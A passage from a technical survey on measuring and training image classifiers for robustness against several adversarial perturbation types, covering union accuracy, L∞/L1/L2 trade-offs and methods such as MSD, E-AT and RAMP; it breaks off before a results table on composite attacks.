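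The lower limit is looser than necessary if the classifier makes mistakes on unaltered images. Those mistakes count as failures under every attack, so adding up the error rates counts them once per attack. Subtracting each attack's drop in accuracy from clean accuracy gives a tighter limit. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and two attacks lower it to 70% and 60%. Subtracting the error rates of 30% and 40% from 100% gives a lower limit of 30%. Subtracting the drops of 20 and 30 percentage points from 90% shows that union accuracy is at least 40%.

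Real gaps are often much smaller than these limits allow. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues observe that accuracy under the strongest single attack is usually very close to accuracy under the per-image worst case. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results fit this. Of the 46 deterministic networks they list at common budgets, only five have a per-image worst-case accuracy more than one point below their accuracy under the strongest single attack, and the largest difference is 2.2 points.

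However, all four AutoAttack components search the same set of perturbations, and on most of those networks one of them breaks nearly every image that the others break. The three L1 attacks on the MNIST network also search a single set, but accuracy under their union is 8.5 points lower than under the strongest attack alone. That network masks its gradients, and each attack missed many images that another one broke. Attacks that use different perturbation types should be even less likely to succeed on the same images, so accuracy under the strongest single attack is a poor substitute for accuracy under their union.

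### Weak attacks raise an average

One of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 networks has accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61% and 31.19% under the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, an average of 41.3%. Including its 64.22% accuracy under Square Attack raises the average to 47.0%, although the network is no more robust. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under all four attacks, is 29.35%. Including Square Attack can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged.

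Adding an attack raises the average accuracy whenever accuracy under that attack is above the current average, so adding FGSM to a test with PGD usually makes a network look better. It can't raise the union accuracy, because an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

Near-duplicate attacks also distort an average. If an evaluator runs BIM, PGD and one rotation attack, two thirds of the average depends on L∞ robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend pairing either BIM or PGD with a different kind of attack instead of running both. They also prefer a short table of diverse, well-tuned attacks to a long one with many similar rows.

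Union accuracy depends on how many attacks the evaluator ran. If one network was tested against four attacks and another against twelve, the first may have the higher union accuracy only because its test was easier. A fair comparison uses the same attacks and budgets for both.

An average does make sense if the attacker's habits are known. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark with nine attack types, describe a version that weights each attack by how often the attacker uses it. They also describe a worst case, but they define it as the highest error under any single attack, so it corresponds to worst single-attack accuracy and can miss the failures that a union would catch. A third option in their framework keeps the errors separate and sets a limit for each attack. (The benchmark's own score, the competitiveness ratio, compares a model with the best known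 result on each attack.)

### What published guidance recommends

Goodfellow, one of the researchers who introduced FGSM, recommends the per-image worst case, calls it attack bundling, and contrasts it with two common formats. A "Many Attack Table" lists the error rate for each attack, for example 3%, 11% and 99%. Readers may conclude that the defence resists two of the three attacks, when the third has defeated it. A "Worst Attack Table" adds the maximum, 99%. The maximum can show that a defence is broken, but a low maximum doesn't show that a defence works.

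The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* likewise includes reporting success rates per example. One reason is that one defence often does better under attack X and another under attack Y, so the separate figures don't show which is better. The union can be used to compare the two directly, provided both are tested under the same threat model.

Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many attacks on an image and see which one works. Goodfellow lists situations where this fails, such as when an online service might ban accounts that submit suspicious variants, or when the attacker might see the image too late to run more than one attack. An attacker with a copy of the network can avoid the ban by testing offline, but still faces the time limit. Union accuracy may be too pessimistic about attackers limited in these ways, but it is still the safer figure for a claim that a defence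 works. The separate rows remain useful for diagnosis because they can reveal gradient masking.

### The attack-by-class table

All the figures so far combine the classes. An attack-by-class table has one row per attack and one column per true class, and each cell holds the robust accuracy for that class under that attack. For the six images it looks like this, with a union row added:

| | Cats | Trucks | All images |
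|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Attack B | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Attack C | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| **Union** | **0%** | **67%** | **33%** |

Each attack leaves at least one cat correctly labelled, but no cat is labelled correctly under all three. The first three rows show that cats are the weaker class, but not that an attacker who can choose among the attacks can get every cat mislabelled.

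The union row has to be computed from the individual images, because the other cells don't determine it. Suppose attack B had broken images 1 and 2, like A, and attack C had broken images 1 and 4. The first three rows would be unchanged, but image 3 would now withstand every attack, so union accuracy would be 33% for cats and 50% overall.

The lowest cell in each class's column, 33% for cats and 67% for trucks, is only an upper limit on that class's entry in the union row. Applying the inequality to each class puts the union between 0% and 33% for cats and at exactly 67% for trucks, so the overall union is between 33% and 50%. This is narrower than the range of 0% to 67% from the "All images" column alone.

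Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, studied the same problem for ordinary image distortions. They asked how precisely a classifier's separate accuracies on clean and distorted images determine the share of images it labels correctly in both versions. For digital distortions of ImageNet pictures, overall accuracies narrowed this share to a range that averaged 23.3 points wide across 44 classifiers. Per-class accuracies reduced the average width to 13.8 points. The same arithmetic applies to two attacks, although these distorted images are not adversarial examples.

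In about half of the classes in that test, the two accuracies determined the overlap exactly. This can happen only if one of the accuracies is 0% or 100%, which is common with the five images per class that Wei and colleagues used. This would be much rarer with the 1,000 per class in CIFAR-10.

### Class weights

The overall figure in any row is a weighted mean of the class figures:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_k w_k \cdot \text{accuracy}_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

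An ordinary test score weights each class by its share of the test images. If all classes are the same size, as in the full CIFAR-10 test set, the overall score is the plain mean of the per-class scores. A subset, such as the first 1,000 test images, may not be balanced.

The same classifier can get considerably different results depending on the weights. The table below shows the class accuracies from the example combined using three sets of weights.

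| Weights | Attacks A and B | Attack C | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cats, 50% trucks | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% cats, 10% trucks | 40% | 67% | 7% |
| 10% cats, 90% trucks | 93% | 67% | 60% |

A and B are the most damaging attacks when most images are cats, and C is the most damaging when most are trucks. An evaluator who knows how often each class will occur in use can weight the classes to match. Equal weights keep the results for a large class from obscuring those for a small one, but the average can still obscure an accuracy of zero on one class, as the 33% in the first row does.

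### What an evaluator should store

All of these figures can be computed from three things: a table of whether the classifier was correct on each image under each attack, each image's true class, and the result on each unaltered image. For 10,000 images and four attacks, the table holds 40,000 yes-or-no values, which fit into five kilobytes.

Papers and leaderboards often publish only overall scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for AI evaluation results, with overall scores in one file and results for individual examples in another. The paper argues that explaining why scores differ often requires the individual results, but its format makes the second file optional.

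Evaluators often stop attacking an image once one attack succeeds, to save computation. This still gives the correct union accuracy, but later attacks never run on images where an earlier one succeeded, so their separate accuracies are unknown. A full attack-by-class table requires running every attack on every image.

The following pseudocode computes all the summaries. It first counts an image as wrong under every attack if the classifier mislabels the unaltered version.

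```
for each image i:
    for each attack a:
        ok[i, a] = clean_correct[i] AND correct[i, a]
    ok[i, "union"] = AND of ok[i, a] over all attacks a

for each row r in (all attacks, "union"):
    accuracy[r] = mean of ok[i, r] over all images i
    for each class k:
        table[r, k] = mean of ok[i, r] over images i of class k
    weighted[r]    = sum of weight[k] * table[r, k] over classes k
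    worst_class[r] = min of table[r, k] over classes k
    class_gap[r]   = max of table[r, k] - worst_class[r]

average_attack = mean of accuracy[a] over attacks a
worst_single   = min of accuracy[a] over attacks a
union          = accuracy["union"]
```

The code assumes that the classifier always gives the same label for the same input. A network with random components may mislabel an image by chance, and each extra attack makes this more likely, so even a useless attack lowers the union. For such networks, Croce and Hein ran the evaluation five times and, for each image, used the attack that did best on average. The raw table must then hold the number of correct answers in the five runs instead of a yes or no.

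## Can one model resist several perturbation types?

A single network can resist several perturbation types, but it usually resists each less well than a network trained against that type alone. This trade-off is unavoidable in one simple artificial task, but much milder on photographs.

### A task where L∞ and L1 robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh analysed a task with two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of numbers, called features, which follow these rules:

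$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The first number is a strong feature, which matches the label with probability p₀. The others are weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is slightly above or below zero, depending on the label. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of thousands predicts it reliably.

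Suppose p₀ is 95%, there are 10,000 weak features and α is 2, so η is 0.02. The sum of the weak features is then on average 200 units on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.04, can move every weak feature by 0.04 towards the wrong label. This shifts the sum of the weak features by 400 but hardly affects the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can use all of it on the strong feature and change it from +1 to −1. The same budget would shift the sum of the weak features by only 2.

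| Classifier | Clean (%) | L∞, budget 0.04 | L1, budget 2 | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95 | 95 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Uses the sum of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 | 49.9 |
| Always answers +1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A classifier needs the strong feature to resist L∞ changes and the weak features to resist L1 changes. Tramèr and Boneh prove in their Theorem 1 that, with these budgets, no classifier, even one that combines both kinds of feature, can have an average accuracy above 50% over the two perturbation types, so none can beat one that always answers +1. Union accuracy cannot exceed the average, so it has the same limit.

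The proof needs only two perturbations. The first shifts all the weak features of an input with label +1 by −2η, so that they point to −1 while the strong feature still points to +1 (with probability p₀). The second reverses the strong feature of an input with label −1, so that its strong feature also points to +1 (with probability p₀) while its weak features still point to −1. The two kinds of altered input have exactly the same distribution but different correct labels, so a classifier's accuracies under the two perturbations add up to exactly 100%. A worst-case attacker can only lower these accuracies.

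A second theorem covers an attacker who can use either L∞ changes or small rotations and shifts. Here the features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. A classifier that ignores all those positions resists these moves, but it must then rely on the weak features, which an L∞ attacker controls. The average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

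Neither theorem sets a limit for real images. The proofs work because the attacks make inputs from different classes indistinguishable. At the usual image budgets, a person can still recognise the object after either attack, so the information needed to classify it remains. The budgets matter even in the artificial task, since Tramèr and Boneh found other settings in which a nonlinear classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 changes. They suggest that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble the features in this task, but the theorems don't test this hypothesis.

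### Max, avg and Multi Steepest Descent

Ordinary adversarial training attacks each training image with one perturbation type. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to extend it:

- **Max** runs a separate attack for each type and trains on the result with the highest loss.
- **Avg** runs the same attacks and trains on all the results.

Max targets union accuracy, while avg targets average accuracy across perturbation types. In both, each attack searches only its own set of perturbations, without using the other attacks' results.

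Maini and colleagues merged the attacks into a single search called Multi Steepest Descent (MSD). At every step it tries one move for each norm and keeps the most damaging:

```
delta = 0
repeat T times:
    compute the gradient of the loss at image + delta
    for each norm p in (L∞, L2, L1):
        candidate[p] = delta + the steepest step for norm p
        candidate[p] = the nearest point within the budget for p
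    delta = the candidate with the highest loss
train on image + delta
```

The L∞ and L2 steps are the same as in ordinary PGD. The L1 step changes the 5 to 20 values with the largest gradients, with the exact number chosen at random. The search might begin with several L∞ steps and then switch to an L1 step if large changes to a few pixels would raise the loss more. The final perturbation always fits the budget for the norm used in the last step.

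All three candidates use the same gradient, which saves time. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, estimate that MSD takes about twice as much computation as training against one type, while max and avg take nearly three times as much.

### Results for the three methods

Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a medium-sized standard network, on CIFAR-10 with each method. They tested the networks on the first 1,000 test images using 15 attacks, most of them with ten restarts. The perturbation budgets were 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The last column in the table below is the difference between union accuracy and accuracy under the most damaging single attack type.

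| Training | Clean (%) | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Union below weakest type by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 0.4 |
| L2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| L1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Max | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 | 4.5 |
| Avg | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 | 1.9 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 1.0 |

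Training on all three types raised union accuracy from 15.6% to as much as 47.0%. Compared with L∞ training, MSD lost less than three points of accuracy against L∞ attacks and gained 37 points against L1 attacks. All three combined methods were more accurate against L2 attacks than even the L2-trained network.

For most of these networks, the attack type they resist least accounts for nearly all the union failures. The max network, however, has low accuracy against both L∞ and L1 attacks, and the two types cause errors on partly different images, so its union accuracy is 4.5 points below the lower of the two.

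On MNIST, the team used a small four-layer network and budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10.

| Training | Clean (%) | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Union below weakest type by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 99.1 | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| L2 only | 99.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| L1 only | 99.3 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Max | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 8.9 |
| Avg | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 | 4.3 |
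| MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 | 4.3 |

MSD again did best, but max and avg swapped places. Max should do better than avg in both tests because it trains directly on the worst case. Its poor result on CIFAR-10 suggests that training got stuck at a bad solution.

The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. Maini and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with each method, using many combinations of step sizes, and tested them with three PGD attacks and the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. Only 10% of the max runs exceeded 40% union accuracy, and avg was even more sensitive to step size. About 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy. Nearly every network passed 50% when tested only with gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking caused most of the failures.

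The comparison isn't perfectly uniform, because the team adjusted the training budgets for max and avg to improve their results. On MNIST, it raised the L1 budget from 10 to 12. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the L2 budget from 0.5 to 0.3 to keep one perturbation type from dominating the others. These changes favoured max and avg, so they don't explain MSD's lead. Still, one team's tuning of its rivals' methods is limited evidence, and a later comparison found much smaller differences.

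### How much does combining the types cost?

Tramèr and Boneh measured how far their networks' union accuracy fell short of the best possible result. They took that to be the lowest accuracy that any specialist, a network trained on a single perturbation type, reached against its own type. One network would achieve this if it matched every specialist against that specialist's own type and its failures overlapped as much as possible.

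Their main CIFAR-10 test used L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and L1 changes of up to 2000/255, or about 7.8. Both budgets are smaller than those of Maini and colleagues, and there was no L2 attack, so the accuracies are higher. The network was a wide ResNet, larger than a ResNet-18. The tests used 1,000 images, with PGD for L∞ and three attacks for L1.

| Training | Clean (%) | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
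| L∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Avg | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Max | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |
| *Best possible, given the specialists* | | *71.0* | *66.2* | *66.2* |

The max network's union accuracy was 5.1 points below the best possible. This is far from the all-or-nothing conflict in the artificial task, where the average accuracy over L∞ and L1 attacks could never exceed 50%. Here that average is 64.1%, and even the network trained only on L1 resisted more than half of the L∞ attacks.

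The shortfall was similar for L∞ changes and rotations, but much larger for three norms on MNIST:

| Test | Best possible union (%) | Best single network | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ (4/255) and L1 (7.8) | 66.2 | 61.1 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ (4/255) and rotations up to 30° with shifts up to 3 pixels | 71.0 | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| MNIST, L∞ (0.3) and the same rotations and shifts | 91.4 | 83.8 | 7.6 |
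| MNIST, L∞ (0.3), L2 (2) and L1 (10) | 71.8 | 52.4 | 19.4 |

Gradient masking is part of the reason for the 19-point shortfall.

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on two types reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they could not find features that resist both types. If so, the networks are failing to generalise from limited data, and more or better data might help. Tramèr and Boneh also noticed that union accuracy was close to the average accuracy over types. This means that a network resists either both types or neither for most images, and some images may be easier to classify robustly.

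Training can also miss easy solutions. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black corners, so a program could check for them and pass the image to the rotation specialist if they are present and to the L∞ specialist if not. This would give the best possible average accuracy, although an attacker might exploit the check. The avg training objective rewards such a rule, but the network's accuracy shows that it did not learn one.

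Maini and colleagues later trained MSD at the same CIFAR-10 budgets with a similar wide network and measured 63.2% union accuracy, 2.1 points above max. They ran their attacks without restarts because they had seen no mention of restarts in the earlier work, but its final version reports 20 restarts for its gradient-based CIFAR-10 attacks. The MSD network may therefore have faced an easier test. The difference can be large, since their MNIST network scored 65.2% in a similar comparison without restarts and, without being retrained, 58.4% in their full evaluation.

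### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

Training against several types from scratch is slow, so Croce and Hein started with a ResNet-18 already trained to resist L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. They continued its training with each of five methods for just three epochs, or passes through the training images. The budgets were 8/255, 0.5 and 12, and the attacks were the two APGD versions from AutoAttack. The figures below are averages over five runs.

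| Method | Clean (%) | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 151 |
| SAT | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| Avg | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Max | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

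SAT (stochastic adversarial training) picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training), Croce and Hein's own method, alternates between L1 and L∞ and never trains on L2.

With all five, the network lost three to five points of L∞ accuracy and gained about 40 points against L1. MSD, max and E-AT finished within half a point of each other, no more than the variation between runs. MSD's earlier leads over max, 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST, did not reappear, so much of that gap was probably because max is hard to train from scratch. The main practical difference here is speed, with E-AT taking about a third as long as max.

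E-AT can leave out L2 because training a linear classifier to resist L1 and L∞ changes can also protect it against L2 changes. The boundary of a linear classifier is flat, so if two altered images are both on the correct side, every blend of the two is as well. A linear classifier that resists all L1 and L∞ changes within budget therefore resists all blends of them too. At the CIFAR-10 budgets, the largest L2 ball that fits inside the L1 and L∞ balls themselves has a radius of only 0.22. Including the blends raises this to about 0.61, more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, but Croce and Hein expected the result to hold approximately. E-AT's L2 accuracy in the table supports this, as it is as high as that of the methods that train on L2.

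The starting network mattered more than the method. When Croce and Hein applied E-AT to one of the most robust L∞ networks of the time, which was far larger than a ResNet-18, union accuracy at the same budgets rose above 51%.

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to prevent the loss of L∞ accuracy during fine-tuning. Their method creates an L∞ and an L1 adversarial example from each training image. If the network labels the L∞ example correctly, a penalty pulls its prediction for the L1 example towards the same answer. The method adds this penalty to a max-style loss over the two examples. To limit the loss of clean accuracy, it also compares the weight changes that ordinary and adversarial training would make, and adds the useful parts of the ordinary changes to the adversarial ones.

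They chose L∞ and L1 as the key pair on the grounds that these two balls have the largest volumes. But at budgets of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, the L2 ball is larger than the L1 ball. A random point in the L1 ball typically has an L2 norm of about 0.3, so most of the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball. The pair is still a sensible choice because these networks resist L∞ and L1 attacks least.

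A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP at these budgets reached 44.6% union accuracy and 81.2% clean accuracy. Fine-tuning existing networks produced union accuracy of up to 53.3%. The 44.6% is lower than the 47.0% that Maini and colleagues reported for MSD, but RAMP was tested against the full AutoAttack and at a slightly larger L∞ budget. The MSD networks that Croce and Hein fine-tuned at the same budgets as RAMP scored 42.6% under APGD.

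### Budgets decide which type dominates

Accuracy against a union of perturbation types depends on the budget for each type. If one type's budget is generous compared with the others, that type will break nearly every image the others break, so accuracy against the union will mostly measure robustness to that type.

Suppose, as a rough example, that the loss depends on only 400 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and rises by 1 for every unit of change in any of them. An L∞ attacker changes all 400 by the full budget, which raises the loss by 400 × 8/255, or about 12.5. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 does best by changing each of the 400 by 0.025, which raises the loss by 10. An L1 attacker with a budget of 12 raises the loss by 12. L∞ is slightly stronger than the other types here, but changing any of the budgets can alter the order.

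The table compares this calculation with measured results for E-AT on a ResNet-18. The middle row comes from Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiment. The other two rows are AutoAttack results reported in *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

| Budgets (L∞, L2, L1) | Calculated rise in loss (L∞, L2, L1) | Measured accuracy in % (L∞, L2, L1) | Union (%) | Dominant type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 3.1, 10, 12 | 73.3, 64.1, 55.4 | 55.4 | L1 |
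| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 12.5, 10, 12 | 44.3, 68.1, 48.7 | 42.2 | L∞, narrowly |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 12.5, 30, 12 | 41.0, 25.5, 52.9 | 25.5 | L2 |

The calculation puts the three types in the right order in every row, partly because 400 is a round number chosen to fit the data. The rows also describe three different networks. But the measured accuracies alone show that each set of budgets has a different dominant type, even though the dataset, architecture and training method are the same.

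In the first row, union accuracy equals L1 accuracy, so every image that withstood the L1 attacks also withstood the other two types. This also holds for all four methods that Jin and colleagues compared at those budgets. A paper could present such a result as robustness to three norms even though only one of them affected the score. With the middle budgets, the L∞ attacks are only slightly stronger than the L1 attacks, and each type breaks some images that the other doesn't, so union accuracy is 2.1 points below L∞ accuracy and 6.5 points below L1 accuracy.

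Budgets can also decide which method looks best:

| Method | Clean / union (%) at 2/255, 0.5, 12 | Clean / union (%) at 8/255, 1.5, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 87.2 / 55.4 | 83.5 / 25.5 |
| Tramèr and Boneh's method | 85.6 / 56.4 | 74.6 / 35.6 |
| RAMP | 86.3 / 59.1 | 74.4 / 37.1 |
| RAMP with S2O | 87.1 / 59.9 | 74.9 / 37.5 |

E-AT is only a point behind Tramèr and Boneh's method in the first column but ten points behind in the second. It never trains on L2 attacks, and an L2 budget of 1.5 is far beyond the radius of about 0.61 that L1 and L∞ training can be expected to cover. However, E-AT's clean accuracy in that column is about nine points higher than that of the other methods, which lost accuracy on ordinary images in gaining L2 robustness.

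S2O, short for second-order statistics optimization, adds a penalty during training that discourages correlations between the network's weights. Jin and colleagues derived it from a theoretical bound on how well robustness carries over from training images to new ones. Adding S2O to RAMP raised union accuracy by 0.8 points at the first set of budgets and 0.4 at the second. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, but in Croce and Hein's experiment the standard deviation of union accuracy across runs was 0.2 to 0.8 points, so S2O's gains could be due to chance.

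### Certified robustness to two norms

All the figures above are upper bounds. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) instead sought guarantees for L∞ and L2 together in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*.

Their starting point is interval bound propagation, which gives every input number a range, such as its original value plus or minus 8/255, and calculates the range of possible values in each layer of the network. The image is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

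Ranges work well for L∞ but badly for L2. The smallest set of ranges that covers an L2 ball of radius 0.5 lets every number change by up to 0.5 at once, which would allow almost any picture. During training, Jiang and colleagues therefore search the L2 ball for an adversarial example and calculate ranges only for a small region around it.

The conflict between norms is severe for certified robustness. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, a network trained for certified L∞ robustness had 6.0% certified L2 accuracy, and one trained for certified L2 robustness had zero certified L∞ accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training against L∞ gives far better L2 results, such as the 59.8% of Croce and Hein's starting network. The certified figures are low partly because the proofs are conservative, so attacks may fail on some of the uncertified images.

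Jiang and colleagues adapted max, avg and random sampling, along with a version of RAMP's penalty, to certified training. These methods improved the union results considerably. The main figure for CIFAR-10 is 25.8%, but it is unclear from the paper whether this is the accuracy reached or the size of the improvement.

### Specialists inside one network

Another approach is to keep several specialist classifiers, each resistant to one perturbation type, and choose between them for each image. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a combination of two specialists may resist neither type, because the attacker can target whichever specialist is weak.

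Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, used a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers exist in several versions, called experts, and a small component called a router picks one version for each input. They built it in four steps:

1. They trained one network against L1 attacks and another against L∞ attacks.
2. They connected the two by a curve. Each point on it is a complete network whose weights are a mixture of the two originals and a third set, which they trained with MSD so that networks all along the curve would be robust.
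3. They picked four networks from the curve, the best on clean images and the best against each of the three norms. To exclude extreme specialists, they considered only networks whose accuracy against their weakest norm was within two points of the best on the curve.
4. They copied the three most sensitive layers of each as experts, shared all other layers, and trained the experts and routers together.

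The baselines were MSD and ERMC, an earlier method based on such curves. All figures are from AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 tests used a wide ResNet, with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The ImageNet-100 tests, which cover 100 of the ImageNet classes, used a small vision transformer, with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 75.

| Dataset and method | Clean (%) | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.65 | 18.32 | 35.90 | 17.42 | 15.86 |
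| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.72 | 17.63 | 33.16 | 24.85 | 15.21 |
| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 58.34 | 19.71 | 36.48 | 28.40 | 18.23 |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.22 | 40.46 | 50.68 | 42.18 | 37.52 |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.90 | 38.20 | 49.80 | 62.10 | 35.84 |
| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 73.58 | 41.96 | 54.34 | 67.62 | 39.65 |

Robust CurveMoE had the highest accuracy in every column and led in union accuracy by more than two points on both datasets. Using five expert layers instead of three raised its union accuracy to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on ImageNet-100. Zhang and Wang didn't test E-AT or RAMP, so the results don't show whether the design beats those methods.

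They also tried an attack made for this design. It stays within an L∞ limit while pushing the router towards the L1 expert and making that expert choose a wrong label. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 14.58% under this attack, compared with 19.71% under the L∞ version of AutoAttack. If the lower figure describes the whole network at the same budget, the network's true union accuracy is at most 14.58%, and it no longer leads ERMC and MSD on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the attack was 38.18%, still slightly above ERMC's union figure.

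The rule that excludes extreme specialists mattered. When Zhang and Wang relaxed the limit from two points to ten on ImageNet-100, accuracy under the L∞ version of AutoAttack rose from 41.96% to 47.53%, but accuracy under the attack on the L1 expert fell from 38.18% to 15.67%. Someone comparing the two networks with AutoAttack alone would have chosen the one that was much easier to break.

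## What happens with attacks outside the tested set?

Accuracy usually falls further, sometimes almost to zero. Union accuracy covers only the perturbation types on the evaluator's list, applied one at a time. A real attacker could combine two types in one image or use a type that isn't on the list.

### Splitting one budget between two types

Tramèr and Boneh defined the affine attack, which mixes two types but makes the attacker share the budget between them. For perturbation types S₁ and S₂, the attacker chooses a share β between 0 and 1, then combines two scaled-down perturbations:

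$$r_1 \in \beta \cdot S_1, \qquad r_2 \in (1-\beta)\cdot S_2$$

If the limits are 30° for rotation and 4/255 for L∞ noise, β = 0.5 allows a rotation of up to 15° with noise of up to 2/255. Setting β to 0 or 1 gives the two ordinary attacks, so a perfect affine search succeeds on every image where either one does.

Against a linear classifier, splitting an attack between two norms does no more damage than using the stronger one alone, because the damage from noise is proportional to its budget. Suppose L∞ noise at full budget lowers the correct class's score by 10 and L1 noise lowers it by 8. Half the budget of each lowers it by 5 + 4 = 9, less than the 10 from L∞ noise alone. Any other split gives a weighted average of 10 and 8, which can't exceed 10.

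In the artificial task from the previous section, a rotation moves the strong feature to one of N positions, and the attacker picks the most damaging one. Halving the number of positions usually reduces the damage by less than half. If half the rotation budget lowers the score by 8 and half the noise budget lowers it by 5, combining them lowers it by 13, even though neither attack alone lowers it by more than 10 at full budget. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this mixture is strictly stronger than the union of the two attacks for linear classifiers in that task, provided all the weights are positive and the strong feature has the largest weight.

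They then tested networks trained with the max method, which trains on the most damaging attack type for each image. For noise with rotation, they drew random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, ran an L∞ attack on each result with the remaining budget, and kept the most damaging one. For L∞ with L1, the attack alternated between updating the two perturbations.

| Dataset and types | Accuracy under the union (%) | Accuracy under the affine attack (%) | Difference |
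|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation with shifts | 83.8 | 62.6 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation with shifts | 65.7 | 56.0 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |

Tramèr and Boneh interpret the last row as consistent with the linear result. However, 3.1 points is 31 of the 1,000 test images, so mixing norms may give a small real gain, which would not be surprising in networks that are only roughly linear. In some artificial settings, a nonlinear classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 changes, but no classifier can resist a mixture of the two.

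### Composite attacks and CARBEN

A composite attack applies several changes one after another, each with its full budget. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) used up to six: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and L∞ noise. The first five each have a single setting, such as the angle of rotation, which the attack adjusts with signed gradient steps like those in BIM.

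The order of the changes affects the result. If a pixel has the value 0.9, brightening it by 0.2 raises it to the maximum of 1, and halving the contrast then gives 0.5. In the opposite order, the pixel goes to 0.45 and then to 0.65. Six changes can come in 720 orders, too many to try on every image. Instead, the attack gives each change a weight for each place in the sequence, applies a blend of the changes using those weights, and follows the gradient to improve them. It then chooses an order based on the weights. This raised the attack's success rate over a random order by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

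(Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues had already used the name "composite adversarial attacks" for a different method, which searches for the best sequence of attacks within one perturbation space, such as L∞.)

The results below are for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Generalised adversarial training (GAT), the team's defence, fine-tunes an L∞-robust network on composite examples.

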